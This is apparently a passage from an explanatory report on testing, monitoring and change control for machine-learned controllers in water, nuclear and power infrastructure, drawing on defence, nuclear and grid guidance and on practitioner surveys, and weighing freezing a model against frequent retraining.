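The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives more detailed advice on test methods. It is written for US government teams that test military systems, so a water utility would use it only as a source of ideas. The department calls it a first release that will need updates as the technology changes.

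According to the department, traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Engineers often test a machine at well-spaced points and estimate its behaviour in between. This works if the machine's performance changes smoothly, but a small change in a learned model's input can cause a large change in its output. A controller might handle demand of 100 and 120 cubic metres an hour but fail at 113.

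The Department of Defense recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. For the worst case, it suggests tests in which each result helps choose the next input, as in a guided fuzzer. It also lists fuzz, metamorphic, differential, combinatorial and adversarial testing as possible methods. If a system keeps learning in operation, regression tests must cover both its average and worst-case performance.

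If the test data are too much like the training data, a good score provides little evidence about unfamiliar conditions, but if they are too different, the model may fail without the testers learning anything useful. The department notes that how to measure this similarity is still a research topic. A utility could at least keep one test set from recent weeks and another from rare events such as heatwaves, and report the two results separately.

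The department's test stages resemble CISA's and run from simulation to pre-production equipment. If a fault found at a late stage comes from the model, engineers may have to go back to the training data and repeat some or all of the earlier work.

Testing continues after release. The department advises testers and users to set performance thresholds that trigger intervention, and to watch for changes in the model or its surroundings that call for retraining or more tests. A deliberate change to the model may also require new test data and another validation. Programmes therefore need to keep test teams and equipment that they would normally have given up. This could be expensive for a small utility. If an engineer needs two days to test each weekly release, testing takes 104 working days a year, nearly half of one person's time.

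The department warns that government testers need a contractual right to access the developer's test information and take part in the tests. A utility that buys a controller would need a similar right to obtain the training log that a failure predictor such as DREAMTEST requires.

### Nuclear plants and power grids

The nuclear regulators of Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint considerations on AI in 2024. They advise developers to consider the consequences of a failure and how much autonomy the system has. Under that approach, a model that suggests maintenance dates would need less scrutiny than one that moves control rods.

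US nuclear plants also have a long-standing rule, 10 CFR 50.59, for changes of every kind. The operator may make a change without prior approval only if the change passes a list of tests. For example, it must not more than minimally increase the likelihood that safety equipment malfunctions, or make possible a malfunction with a different result from any already evaluated. Retraining makes both hard to show, because it can replace old failures with new ones. The US regulator has been revising its rules under a presidential order of May 2025, so an operator would need to check the current text.

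In North America, the reliability organisation NERC regulates changes to power grid control systems through a cybersecurity standard, CIP-010. Version 4 requires operators of the more important systems to keep a baseline record of their software, authorise changes to the software and update the record within 30 days of a change. For the most important systems, operators must also test changes before using them in production and check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days.

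These intervals are long for a model that changes every week. Four more versions could enter service before the operator had to record the first, and five could enter and leave service between two checks for unauthorised changes. The baseline must list custom software, but it is debatable whether changing only a program's weights makes it different software. The required tests cover security controls, such as passwords and open network ports. A controller could pass them all and still overload a line, so a grid operator needs separate tests of the model's decisions.

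### What practitioners report

Many practitioners appear to monitor their models less than this guidance recommends. In a survey of 188 practitioners in 25 countries, published in 2024, Eduardo Zimelewicz, Marcos Kalinowski and colleagues found that many machine learning models in production were not monitored. Teams that did monitor mainly tracked inputs, outputs and decisions. For a reservoir, these records could all look normal while the water ran low. Respondents also said they had to build their own monitoring tools and struggled to choose suitable measures.

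RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers for a 2024 report on why AI projects fail. One leading cause was that managers misunderstood or failed to explain what problem the AI should solve. The Department of Defense cites this report when it warns that specifications and contractors' incentives may not match what users need. In its example, a chemical detector's developers are rewarded only for catching attacks. Training would heavily penalise missed attacks, and the detector could raise so many false alarms that nobody could use it. Similarly, a supplier paid only to prevent overflows might deliver a controller that keeps the reservoir too low.

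Neither study focused on water or power companies, so they can't show whether infrastructure operators are more careful than other companies. Nor can they show whether practice has improved since the military guidebook and the 2025 cybersecurity guidance, because both studies came earlier. The survey also relied on practitioners' reports of their own work, and people who neglect monitoring may be less willing to answer questions about it.

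### For and against freezing

The best argument for freezing is that it gives evidence time to accumulate. If a utility with 40 similar reservoirs installed a new version every quarter instead of every week, each version would run for about 3,640 days across the reservoirs. That is more than the 2,995 clean days needed to support a limit of one bad day in 1,000, provided the reservoirs didn't all have the same weather. Freezing also makes accidents easier to investigate, because fewer versions could have caused them.

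But the evidence stays valid only while conditions stay the same. Suppose a frozen controller starts with five bad days in 10,000, and drift adds one more every month. The controller reaches the limit of one in 1,000 after five months. With 40 reservoirs, the utility would need at least 75 clean days, half of that time, to show that the controller had met the limit at the start. With one reservoir, the controller would cross the limit nearly eight years before the utility had enough evidence.

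Freezing also preserves any fault that testing missed. The Department of Defense reports that autonomous weapons must pass a review before use, which includes showing that engineers can reprogram them quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. A utility that freezes its controller needs a similar way to make urgent repairs, with a short set of tests prepared in advance. Otherwise, it would have to choose between running a version it knows is faulty and installing one it has hardly tested.

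The utility could also retrain every week without installing every result. The version in service would stay frozen while engineers tested each new candidate in the simulator and in shadow mode. They would replace the old version only if monitoring showed drift or a candidate did clearly better on held-back days. This keeps most of the benefit of freezing while demand is stable, and a recently trained replacement is ready if demand changes. It works only if monitoring detects drift in time, including drift that demand records don't show, such as pump wear.
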